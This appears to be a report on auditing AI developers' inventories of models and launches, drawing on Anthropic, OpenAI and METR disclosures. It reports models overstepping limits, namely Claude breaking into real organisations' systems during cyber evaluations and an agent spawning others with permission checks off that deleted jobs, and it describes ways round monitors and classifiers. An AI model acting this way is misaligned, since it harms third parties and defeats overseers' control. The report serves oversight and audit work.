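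Staged rollouts cause a similar problem. If replacing one snapshot with another would give an S of 3.0, moving 10% of the traffic to the new snapshot would shift the averages by about a tenth as much, giving an S of about 0.3. A developer could complete the replacement in ten such steps, a few days apart, and S would probably never reach 1.0.

*API-TAIL* (2026) measured how hard it is to detect a partial switch, in which a different model answers only some requests. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, adapted versions of two existing tests had no power to detect it. One was Model Equality Testing. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compares the API with a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. Settings vary so much among honest providers that a test lenient enough to pass them all also passed the partial switches.

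The method in *API-TAIL* also needs a copy of the model. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. That setting closely resembles a staged rollout.

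A model can also change in ways that don't show in the answers it gives after step-by-step reasoning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and oversight shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked normal until that share reached 90%. An auditor should therefore test both modes where the API allows it. Kaplan recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to measure the noise, and reporting with every "no change" result how large a change the test could have missed.

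A developer could defeat the monitor by recognising its queries and sending them to the old model. The queries could stand out because an hourly prompt of "x" is unusual. Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught doing this would damage the company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Ordinary restrictions can also interfere with monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI made one-token checks through OpenRouter impossible for GPT-4.1 models by requiring at least 16 tokens of output, though it did not impose this minimum on its own API.

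The auditor can check the monitor against changes that the developer did list to estimate how much a lack of alerts should lower the chance of an unlisted change. Suppose the monitor raised an alert for six of ten listed changes, and the auditor initially put the chance of an unlisted change in a given quarter at 30%. If the monitor never raises false alarms, a quarter without alerts lowers that chance to about 15%. The true figure is probably higher, because developers are more likely to leave small changes off the list, and those are harder to detect.

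Monitoring an API also provides little information about a chatbot that runs on the same family of models. Seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered both, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using. Models that a developer uses only internally have no public endpoint to query, so an absence of alerts is no evidence about whether they have changed.

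## Internal-only models: Anthropic's Model 2 and METR's 2026 assessment

Outsiders can't query a model that only the developer's staff use, so they usually learn of it when the developer decides to tell them. Anthropic described two unreleased models in August 2026. Earlier that year, METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, worked with the internal models of four companies.

### Why an internal launch has no single date

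A public release begins when customers gain access, but internal use tends to spread gradually. Suppose five researchers start using a new model on 1 March, while it is still in training. On 20 March, 40 engineers get it as an option in their coding tool, and on 10 April it becomes the default for 2,000 staff. The safety team signs its review on 2 April. The review is 32 days late if internal deployment began with the researchers, 13 days late if it began with the engineers, and eight days early if it began when the model became the default. The auditor can't tell whether this launch is a deviation until the rule specifies which event starts internal use.

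There are also many models to consider. During training, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, so they can restart after a crash or compare versions. Saving one every six hours for 60 days produces 240 checkpoints, each with its own hash. Staff may never query most of them, but anyone with access can load one and use it.

Anthropic says it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An "unreleased" model can therefore be a discarded experiment or one that engineers rely on every day.

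### What Anthropic disclosed about Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. The 186-page report describes the company's models and their risks as of 15 July, and reveals two models labelled Model 1 and Model 2.

According to thezvi's summary of the disclosure in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already announced, and the company does not expect to deploy it widely, either internally or externally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes both unreleased models as successors to Mythos 5. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither identifies a snapshot. An auditor would have to match each label to hashes, because a label like "Model 2" could cover one set of weights or a series of them.

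Model 2 is for internal use only. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that staff use it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic says Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a smaller improvement than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On CoBench, a set of 449 real research and development problems from inside Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. thezvi equates that lead to about a month of progress and guesses that this estimate is too low,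 because Anthropic may not have given an internal model the usual range of general skills.

These figures matter to an auditor because Anthropic's duty to disclose an internal model depends on how its risks compare with those of earlier models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must cover an internal model only if the company has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

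A 12-point lead on research problems might pass that test, though a lead of 1.5 points on the index might be too small. Model 1 probably wouldn't pass if it resembles models that Anthropic had already assessed. The policy lets Anthropic include extra models voluntarily, so it may have disclosed more than it had to. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to report internal models similar to existing ones, so an auditor can't rely on the report as a full list of internal deployments.

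The August report has a section on Anthropic's process for reviewing models before internal deployment, which is a control that an auditor could test. For Model 1 and Model 2, the auditor would ask for the completed reviews and compare their dates with when staff first used each model.

### How long a model can stay out of sight

Outsiders learned about Model 2 on 14 August, at least 30 days after staff began using it, since it was already in use by 15 July. Thirty days is also the longest interval the policy allows between a report's coverage date and its publication.

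Anthropic staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card. Anthropic published the full *System Card* (2026) 42 days later, on 7 April.

The policy permits much longer gaps, because Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report only every three to six months. The next report after August's was due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027. If staff began using a new model on 16 July, the day after the coverage date, outsiders might wait between 121 and 213 days to read about it.

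A separate rule for riskier models can shorten the wait. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, not from first use. If staff used a model for ten weeks before the determination, Anthropic could publish 100 days after first use and still be on time. An auditor testing this rule needs the date of first use, the evaluation results and the dated determination, because a long delay between the results and the determination would otherwise be easy to miss.

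A Risk Report also describes a single day, whereas an auditor's population covers a period. If consecutive reports had coverage dates of 15 July and 15 January, a model that staff used only from September to December would not be in service on either date. Anthropic commits to reviewing decisions to deploy in-scope models internally between reports. But it defines in-scope internal models as those deployed on the coverage date, so it is unclear whether a retired model would count. Anthropic says a report may include more recent information, but it does not guarantee completeness for anything after the coverage date.

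The policy changed several times while these models were in development or use. Anthropic (2026) lists versions that took effect on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. The May version changed the rules on when to publish an analysis of an individual model. The auditor would need the date of first use to know which version applied to Model 2. The date isn't enough for Mythos Preview, because staff got the early version of the model on the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

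GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Members of Congress have had limited success in getting more information. In a letter of 2 September 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released logs he had requested or answered his question about how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container in the past year. The office also asked about the status of an internal research model.

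### METR's access to four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one named model. This approach suits internal models because their risk depends heavily on what the company lets them do and who monitors them.

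Each company gave METR access to its "most capable internal model(s)" at the time and to the models' raw step-by-step reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also answered questionnaires and supplied non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

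METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. That statement can cover only evidence METR saw and left out, not evidence a company never showed it. Companies could also withdraw from the pilot silently, so readers can't tell from the four names whether another company had started and dropped out.

Access to a model proves that the model exists, but not that the company has nothing stronger. To verify that no stronger model existed, METR would have needed a source the company had not prepared for the assessment. Without one, the company's own selection determines which models count as the "most capable internal model(s)". Even an honest company could find this selection difficult. Mythos Preview beat the newer Mythos 5 on CoBench, so selecting by version number could have given a different result from selecting by test score.

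A company's strongest internal model can also change during the audit period. Anthropic's staff got the early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the ninth day of METR's window, so a list of Anthropic's strongest internal models that was correct on 16 February would have been out of date by then. An auditor should therefore ask which model was strongest on each day of the period, or at least ask for every change during it.

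Computing records can partly check whether a company has disclosed all its models. Suppose a company's data centres performed 10 × 10^25 training operations in one quarter, and the models it showed the auditor account for 7 × 10^25. The remaining 3 × 10^25 might have gone to failed runs and small experiments, or some of it might have trained a model the company didn't disclose. The company would have to explain the difference with job records. Even a small remainder could include an important model, because a developer can fine-tune an existing model into a much more useful one with comparatively little computation.

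An auditor could also survey a developer's staff, asking which models they had used and since when. METR ran a similar survey of 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work. Staff would not remember dates reliably, but any model they named that was missing from the inventory would be worth investigating.

METR selected the strongest models because it wanted to assess risk. That choice makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't establish how many internal deployments there were. A company might have one leading model and 20 weaker ones with access to sensitive systems, all of which required review under the company's own rules.

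In a later, narrower outside check of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can criticise its reasoning about Model 2, but they cannot discover any further model that the report omits. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work because Anthropic has since announced a new approach that gives independent evaluators greater access to information.

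METR is continuing the pilots and now lists Amazon among the participating companies. It also discloses that the companies give it model access and tokens (free use of their models) for its evaluations and other research.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, would go further by having auditors examine a company's internal deployments as well as its public products, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Continuous verification has an advantage for internal models because a four-week audit can't reveal a model that staff start using in week five.

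### Two definitions of internal deployment

Companies and evaluators use "internal deployment" in two senses. In the narrower sense, a model is internally deployed if only the developer can use it. In the other, it is internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, such as changing production code, running experiments or handling other models' weights, even if customers can use it too.

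The table applies both definitions to the three Anthropic models.

| Model | Exclusive to the developer? | Used for privileged tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes at first; no once selected customers had access | Probably: Anthropic used it heavily inside the company |
| Model 1 | Yes | Unclear: the auditor would need records of its tasks and permissions |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes, given its heavy use for coding and agent work |

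Mythos Preview shows the weakness of the exclusive definition. Anthropic used the model heavily itself while also offering it to certain customers. Under that definition, the model left the internal population when the first customer got access, even though staff were using it as before. Any review rule that applied only to internal deployments would also have stopped applying. A review for release might not fill the gap, because staff can have the model do things that customers can't, such as edit Anthropic's training code.

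The task-based definition has the opposite weakness. An unreleased model that 2,000 employees use to draft emails and summarise documents may fall outside the definition because it has no special permissions. Employees might still give it confidential plans or get harmful advice from it. The definition also requires someone to decide which tasks are privileged, and engineers may give a model such a task long after its launch.

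An auditor compiling the list should include any model that meets either definition, and any other use of a model by staff or internal systems. The review rule can then cover fewer models than the list. Each entry needs separate fields for who can use the model and what it can do, with a date for every change. The entry for Mythos Preview would then have at least two dates, for the start of staff use and the start of customer access, instead of moving from one category to another.

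### Deciding which checkpoints need a review

Researchers could reasonably object that a list this broad would slow their work. If each of the 240 checkpoints in the earlier example needed a two-hour review, the reviews would take 480 hours, or 12 weeks of one person's time. Most of that time would go to models nobody used. Researchers might respond by saving fewer checkpoints or by testing them outside the official systems, which would leave the auditor with worse records than before.

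A developer can avoid most of this burden by logging every checkpoint automatically and requiring a review only when use passes a threshold. The threshold can be based on the number of users, the model's permissions or how long the model stays in use. The thresholds below are invented, but they show which records an auditor would need and how a launch could stay under each one.

| Trigger | Example of a threshold | Record to check | How a launch could escape |
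|---|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 25 staff accounts | Login records | One account runs thousands of agents |
| Permissions | Can change production code or read other models' weights | Access-control records | The model acts through an employee's account |
| Duration | In use on more than 14 days | Logs of requests to the model | Engineers replace the checkpoint every 13 days |

The permissions trigger is probably the most useful, because a single agent able to alter training data could do more damage than a chatbot with hundreds of users. Access-control systems also record when someone grants a permission, which gives the auditor a precise date. The trigger has to count permissions that the model inherits from the person running it.

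The duration trigger needs to apply to a series of related checkpoints rather than to each hash. Otherwise a team that updates its model every week could use the model for a year without a review. The developer would have to decide when a checkpoint starts a new series, and the auditor could compare those decisions with the training records.

Anthropic's test of "large-scale, fully autonomous research" combines scale with permissions, but the policy gives no number for either. If a person approves one step in every hundred, the research might not be fully autonomous. A threshold such as "more than 50 experiments without human approval in any week" would be cruder but much easier to test.

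### The dates that OpenAI's review gates provide

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI says it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. These reviews give an auditor two dated decisions for each released model and one for a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, so there should be a written argument to inspect as well as a sign-off.

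For each gate, the auditor can compare the approval with a record that OpenAI's systems create as people use the model.

| Event | Date from the review | Date from the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Research to staff use | Approval for staff use | First request from an account outside the research team |
| Staff use to release | Approval for release | First request from a customer's account |
| Pause and restart | Order to stop; approval to resume | Last request before the pause; first request after it |

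If the first staff request came before the approval, the launch is a deviation. If there are staff requests but no approval, the auditor should check whether the inventory includes the model. Researchers might still be making heavy use of a model that has no staff requests, and the gates do not cover that use. Hundreds of people could work with a model for months while OpenAI still classed it as research. The auditor would want a written definition of "research", preferably with triggers like those above.

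OpenAI also has rules for the research stage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said in August 2026 that the requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk. So the date when staff assign or raise a risk level also matters. If test results pointed to a higher level on 3 May and staff raised it on 24 May, the model spent three weeks under rules that may have been too weak, and the records from neither gate would show this.

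In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing a model that its staff were already using. The auditor can check such a pause against the request logs. Any request the model answered between the order to stop and the approval to resume needs an explanation. If engineers changed the weights by training the model further during the pause, its return to service is a new launch event with a new snapshot, and the original approval may no longer cover it.

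All these comparisons depend on the logs labelling users correctly. If the systems record an outside contractor as staff, a model can reach people outside the company without any apparent release. Anthropic's systems misclassified contractors' traffic as internal for eleven months.

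## Traffic that escaped a safeguard: Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose contractors talk to its models and rate the answers on what it calls human feedback platforms. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that these platforms had run for about eleven months without the company's filters against biological weapons. The models were in Anthropic's records and had been reviewed, but this way of accessing them had been neither recorded nor reviewed.

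### How the filters came to be off

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers that check conversations and block help with building a biological weapon. Until April 2026, they did not check conversations on the human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

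The cause was a flag, a label attached to each request, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no alert would have reached a reviewer if a contractor had asked for something dangerous.

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan let some users work with models without classifier restrictions on the output, and Anthropic was to vet those users manually. The contractors also worked without these restrictions, but only the vendors vetted them. Anthropic now says many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

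In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outside tip exposed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web doesn't report whether the tip also led the company to the missing classifiers.

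### Anthropic's assessment of the harm

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

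An auditor can learn from the 62 transcripts how often Sonnet 5 raised a false alarm, but nothing about the harmful conversations it failed to flag. The red-teaming transcripts could help, because Anthropic knows what the red-teamers were trying to do. An auditor would ask how many serious attempts they made to get help with biological weapons. If they made 400, Sonnet 5 caught about 95% of them, but if they made 4,000, it caught fewer than 10%.

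The argument from short conversations is disputable. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the reasoning that meaningful help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi thinks a single exchange could help a great deal if the attacker is stuck on one problem. A contractor could also have spread a long project over many short conversations, which Anthropic could check by grouping the transcripts by person.

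The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. That report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic has since revised the February rating to low, and wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. (The company raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low in August as well, but because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.)

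So far, Anthropic has done most of the assessment of harm itself. The outside review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered the report's section on misalignment, not the one on biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the whole report, but had not done so when the report came out.

### Why a list of models was not enough

In February, Anthropic listed all Claude models by release date in an appendix. If an auditor had checked every model on such a list and found a signed review for each, with test results showing that the classifiers blocked dangerous requests, the auditor would have recorded no deviations. Checking every model instead of a sample would have made no difference, because a list of models does not include vendors' platforms.

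An audit should count each model together with its route of access and the safeguards on that route. A route of access is any way requests reach a model, such as the public API, the staff's coding tools or a contractor platform. If a developer launches eight models in a year and opens each to customers, staff and vendors, there are 24 combinations. If the vendor route has no classifiers, eight of the 24 combinations need an explanation, but an auditor who counted only models would find nothing wrong with any of the eight models.

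This needn't mean 24 full reviews, because one review can cover several routes if they have the same safeguards. But a review that assumes active classifiers covers only the routes where they are active. Opening a new route to an old model or exempting an existing route from a safeguard should therefore count as a launch event. The change record described earlier already has fields for filters and routing, but someone has to fill them in for contractors as well as customers.

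The classifier is also a control, and its population is every exchange it should have checked. An auditor testing the classifier would count about 133 million deviations from the gap, less any exchanges with a valid exemption, while an auditor testing the pre-launch review would count a few unreviewed combinations of model and route. Both counts are correct, so the audit report has to specify which control the auditor tested.

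### Searching for exchanges with no classifier result

An auditor could have found the gap by taking a record of the requests themselves, such as server logs or stored transcripts, and searching it for exchanges that had no classifier result. The classifier's own log would not have shown these exchanges, because the flag had switched the classifier off. If a classifier records only its alerts, a route where it never runs looks the same as a route where it runs and finds nothing. The developer therefore needs to record a result for each exchange, including "nothing found".

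One ordinary day of data would probably have been enough for the search, since 133 million exchanges over eleven months average about 400,000 a day. The table shows how the result might have looked. All its figures are invented except the vendor total, which is Anthropic's daily average.

| Route | Exchanges in one day | With a classifier result | With an approved exemption | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
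| Public API and chatbot | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal red team | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Vendor platforms | 400,000 | 0 | 0 | 400,000 |

The search could still fail if an engineer filled in the exemption column from the internal-use flag, because all 400,000 vendor exchanges would then count as approved. The auditor needs a separate record of who was entitled to an exemption, such as the payroll or the signed vetting decisions, and should compare it with the accounts whose requests carried the flag. If all the vendors' traffic came through one shared account, that account would show hundreds of thousands of conversations a day, far more than one employee could hold.

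Exemption flags should also have their own inventory, which lists the safeguards each flag disables, who may use it, who approved it and when it expires. An auditor reading such an entry for Anthropic's flag might have asked why it disabled logging. A red-teamer may need blocking turned off, but that is a reason to keep more records of the conversation.

### The search of Anthropic's cyber evaluations

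On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old records for a different kind of failure. It looked for signs that Claude had reached the real internet during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into simulated computers.

The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these as runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access, although the figure is sometimes taken, including by thezvi, as the number of runs with open access. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, and these involved six runs. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic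 and its evaluation partner Irregular had left the connection open.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's list was incomplete, so examining all of it instead of a sample was less thorough than it looked. (A later section covers when auditors examine a whole list.) In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a further set of evaluations with internet access, and among them a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission to the first scan's reliance on a search by AI agents. The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had a large volume of transcripts.

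On 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. On 2 September it complained that the company had not fully answered. The questions were the right ones to ask, because a count of three incidents means little unless readers know where Anthropic looked.

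Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

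Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging but not strong evidence that there were no more, because a search that caught 80% of such incidents would find all four 41% of the time. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in which Claude had worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company considers these much less severe, so they don't contradict the September result.

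Network logs would have been a better starting point than transcripts that staff thought might involve the internet, because the logs record outside connections whether or not anyone expected them. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. The search began only because another company disclosed a failure, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months.

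### What Anthropic's internal monitoring covers now

Anthropic also has AI monitors that check records of its staff's use of Claude after the fact. The August report describes their coverage, and ai.rud.is breaks it down by type of traffic. The figures apply to most but not all internal users.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitors checked |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
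| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If ten requests in an evaluation run would each have revealed the problem, and requests were sampled independently, the monitor had about a 2% chance of checking at least one of them.

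Anthropic did not monitor some use at all. In one case in the August report, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Staff noticed the deletions, not the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

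At the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". Anthropic conceded that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For its internal cyber evaluations, a new classifier now looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, though some of these environments remained paused until staff could review them or a newer version was ready.

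Coverage of "most" agent use leaves some uncovered, and Anthropic has not said what share. The company was also still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. It has asked outside partners to do the real-time monitoring of tests they run on their own systems. An auditor checking those tests would need the partners' logs as well as Anthropic's.

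## Reconciling one developer's inventory against independent records

Reconciliation means matching the developer's inventory item by item against records kept for another purpose, and explaining every difference. Comparing totals is quicker but can miss errors that cancel out. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) mentions two Norwegian registers of tuberculosis deaths whose totals for 1977 to 1989 agreed well. A case-by-case comparison showed that the mortality register had underreported about a third of the deaths and overreported another third.

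Suppose a developer has a policy that requires a signed safety review before every launch event. Its inventory lists 30 launch events for the year, and the auditor wants to know whether there were more.

### Fixing the period and obtaining the list

The auditor first sets the audit period and the cut-off rule, which assigns each launch to a year. In the illustration, the period runs from 1 January to 31 December in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A launch belongs to that year if the first request from anyone outside the team that built the model or change came between those dates. The auditor should settle both before seeing any records, so that nobody can argue for different dates or a different rule to move an inconvenient launch into another year.

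Next, the auditor obtains the inventory together with the query that produced it. An inventory is usually a spreadsheet exported from a database, and the query determines which rows it includes. If the query selected only models with the status "released", the spreadsheet would omit a rollout that staff abandoned halfway, even though it was in the database. The accounting firm BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* warns of this problem, and of exports that someone has filtered or edited without leaving a trace. It advises auditors to find out who can change a report's logic, not just run it, and whether the logic changed during the period.

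The safest approach is for the auditor to watch staff run the query and record its text, the time it was run and the number of rows returned. In the illustration, the auditor has staff run the query again without the status filter and gets the same 30 events. The spreadsheet therefore matches the database, but the database may still be incomplete.

In financial audits this work is not optional. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* says an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. Auditors often do too little of this. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), about 17% of the comment forms from its 2021 and 2022 inspections involved insufficient testing of company data and reports. (A comment form is the inspectors' first notice to an audit firm of a deficiency,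 so the figure is a share of problems found, not of all audits.)

The requirement also applies to many of the records an auditor might use as a check. The South African Institute of Chartered Accountants' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2017) gives a list of all changes to a company's systems as one example of company-produced information. A developer's deployment log is such a list, so the auditor needs some evidence that the log is complete before using it to test the inventory.

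Banks have more experience than AI developers of keeping lists of models, though theirs are mostly statistical models for purposes such as estimating risk. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance describes keeping comprehensive information on models "under development or in use" as common practice. AI developers could usefully list models under development too. If a model enters the inventory during training, an auditor can ask what became of it, and its launch is less likely to go unlisted because someone forgot to file a form at the end.

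Under the guidance, internal auditors check whether a bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not apply directly to the models that concern an AI auditor. Banks also face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Its short passage on inventories doesn't explain how to test one for completeness. Even the supervisor has had trouble with its own inventory. The Federal Reserve OIG (2022), the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general, reviewed one of the Board's divisions and found that it should bring its model inventory into line with the guidance then in force. The OIG also recommended documenting which models were in use before validation, which is comparable to launching an AI model before review.

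### Choosing records that other people keep

Accountants have a standard test for debts missing from a company's books, called the search for unrecorded liabilities. SAICA repeats the sources that the international standards suggest: payments made after the year's end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and reports of goods received that match no invoice. If a company pays in January for goods that arrived in December, it owed the money at the end of December, even if it hadn't recorded the debt.

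The records an AI developer produces after launching a model are also strong evidence of the launch. The developer bills customers for using the model and, when it withdraws the model, tells them to move to another.

The table describes eight records an auditor could request.

| Record | Launches it can reveal | Launches it can miss | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving logs | Snapshots that customers used, including in partial rollouts | Models on separate servers; prompt changes, if the log holds only the weights' hash | Infrastructure engineers |
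| Weight-storage access | Any model whose weights someone loaded or copied, including for internal use | Prompt, filter and routing changes; later uses of a copy already on a server | Storage and security administrators |
| Compute reservations | Internal models that run for long periods; fine-tuning runs | Small models that share another job's processors; prompt changes | Cluster managers, and the teams that label their own jobs |
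| Billing codes | New paid products and variants for particular customers | Free or internal use; updates sold under an old code | Finance staff |
| Access groups | Models newly opened to staff or contractors | Models reached through a shared account or another AI system | IT and security administrators |
| API model lists | New public names | Updates behind an existing alias; internal models | Product staff, though outsiders may hold old copies |
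| Cloud marketplaces | Versions that another company hosts and sells | Models the developer offers only on its own servers | The cloud company; the developer can alter only its own copy |
| Retirement notices | Old models that nobody listed at launch | Models still in use, or withdrawn without notice | Product staff, though customers keep the emails |

Dates of drift alerts can serve as a further record.

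No single record in the table covers every kind of launch. Serving logs and API lists cover public models well but internal ones poorly, and the reverse is true of compute reservations and access groups, so an auditor should use at least one record from each group. Prompt-only changes are the hardest to find, and for those the auditor also needs the history of the text that production systems sent to the model.

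Access groups can mislead for internal models because one AI system may call another. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal set-ups in which an orchestration layer, software that coordinates several models, chooses which to use. The access records might show only that layer's account, however many models it called. However, access records can date events that customers do not hear about at the time, such as the pause in staff use that OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes.

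The auditor has to secure the records early, since companies delete logs to save money and protect privacy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a hypothetical audit finding in which a company had deleted key data under its standard retention rules before anyone investigated. If a developer keeps serving logs for 90 days, an auditor who arrives in January can't use them to find a model that ran only in the spring. The paper also suggests letting auditors examine sensitive records in a "clean room", a monitored environment from which they cannot export data. This weakens the objection that server logs are too confidential to show outsiders.

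Outsiders currently rarely have this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies logs and organisational documents as "outside-the-box" access and notes that third parties can often only query a model, and only if the developer agrees. Reconciliation is impossible under those limits and requires a right of access like the one in the Illinois bill.

### Matching on hash and date

Gjertsen and colleagues could compare Norwegian registers case by case because every resident has an 11-digit identification number. Where a number was wrong or incomplete, they recovered it from the person's name, date of birth and other details. For models, a snapshot hash serves as the identification number. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends using hashes to verify that the version a developer tested is the version it deployed, and the auditor can check this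 while matching records.

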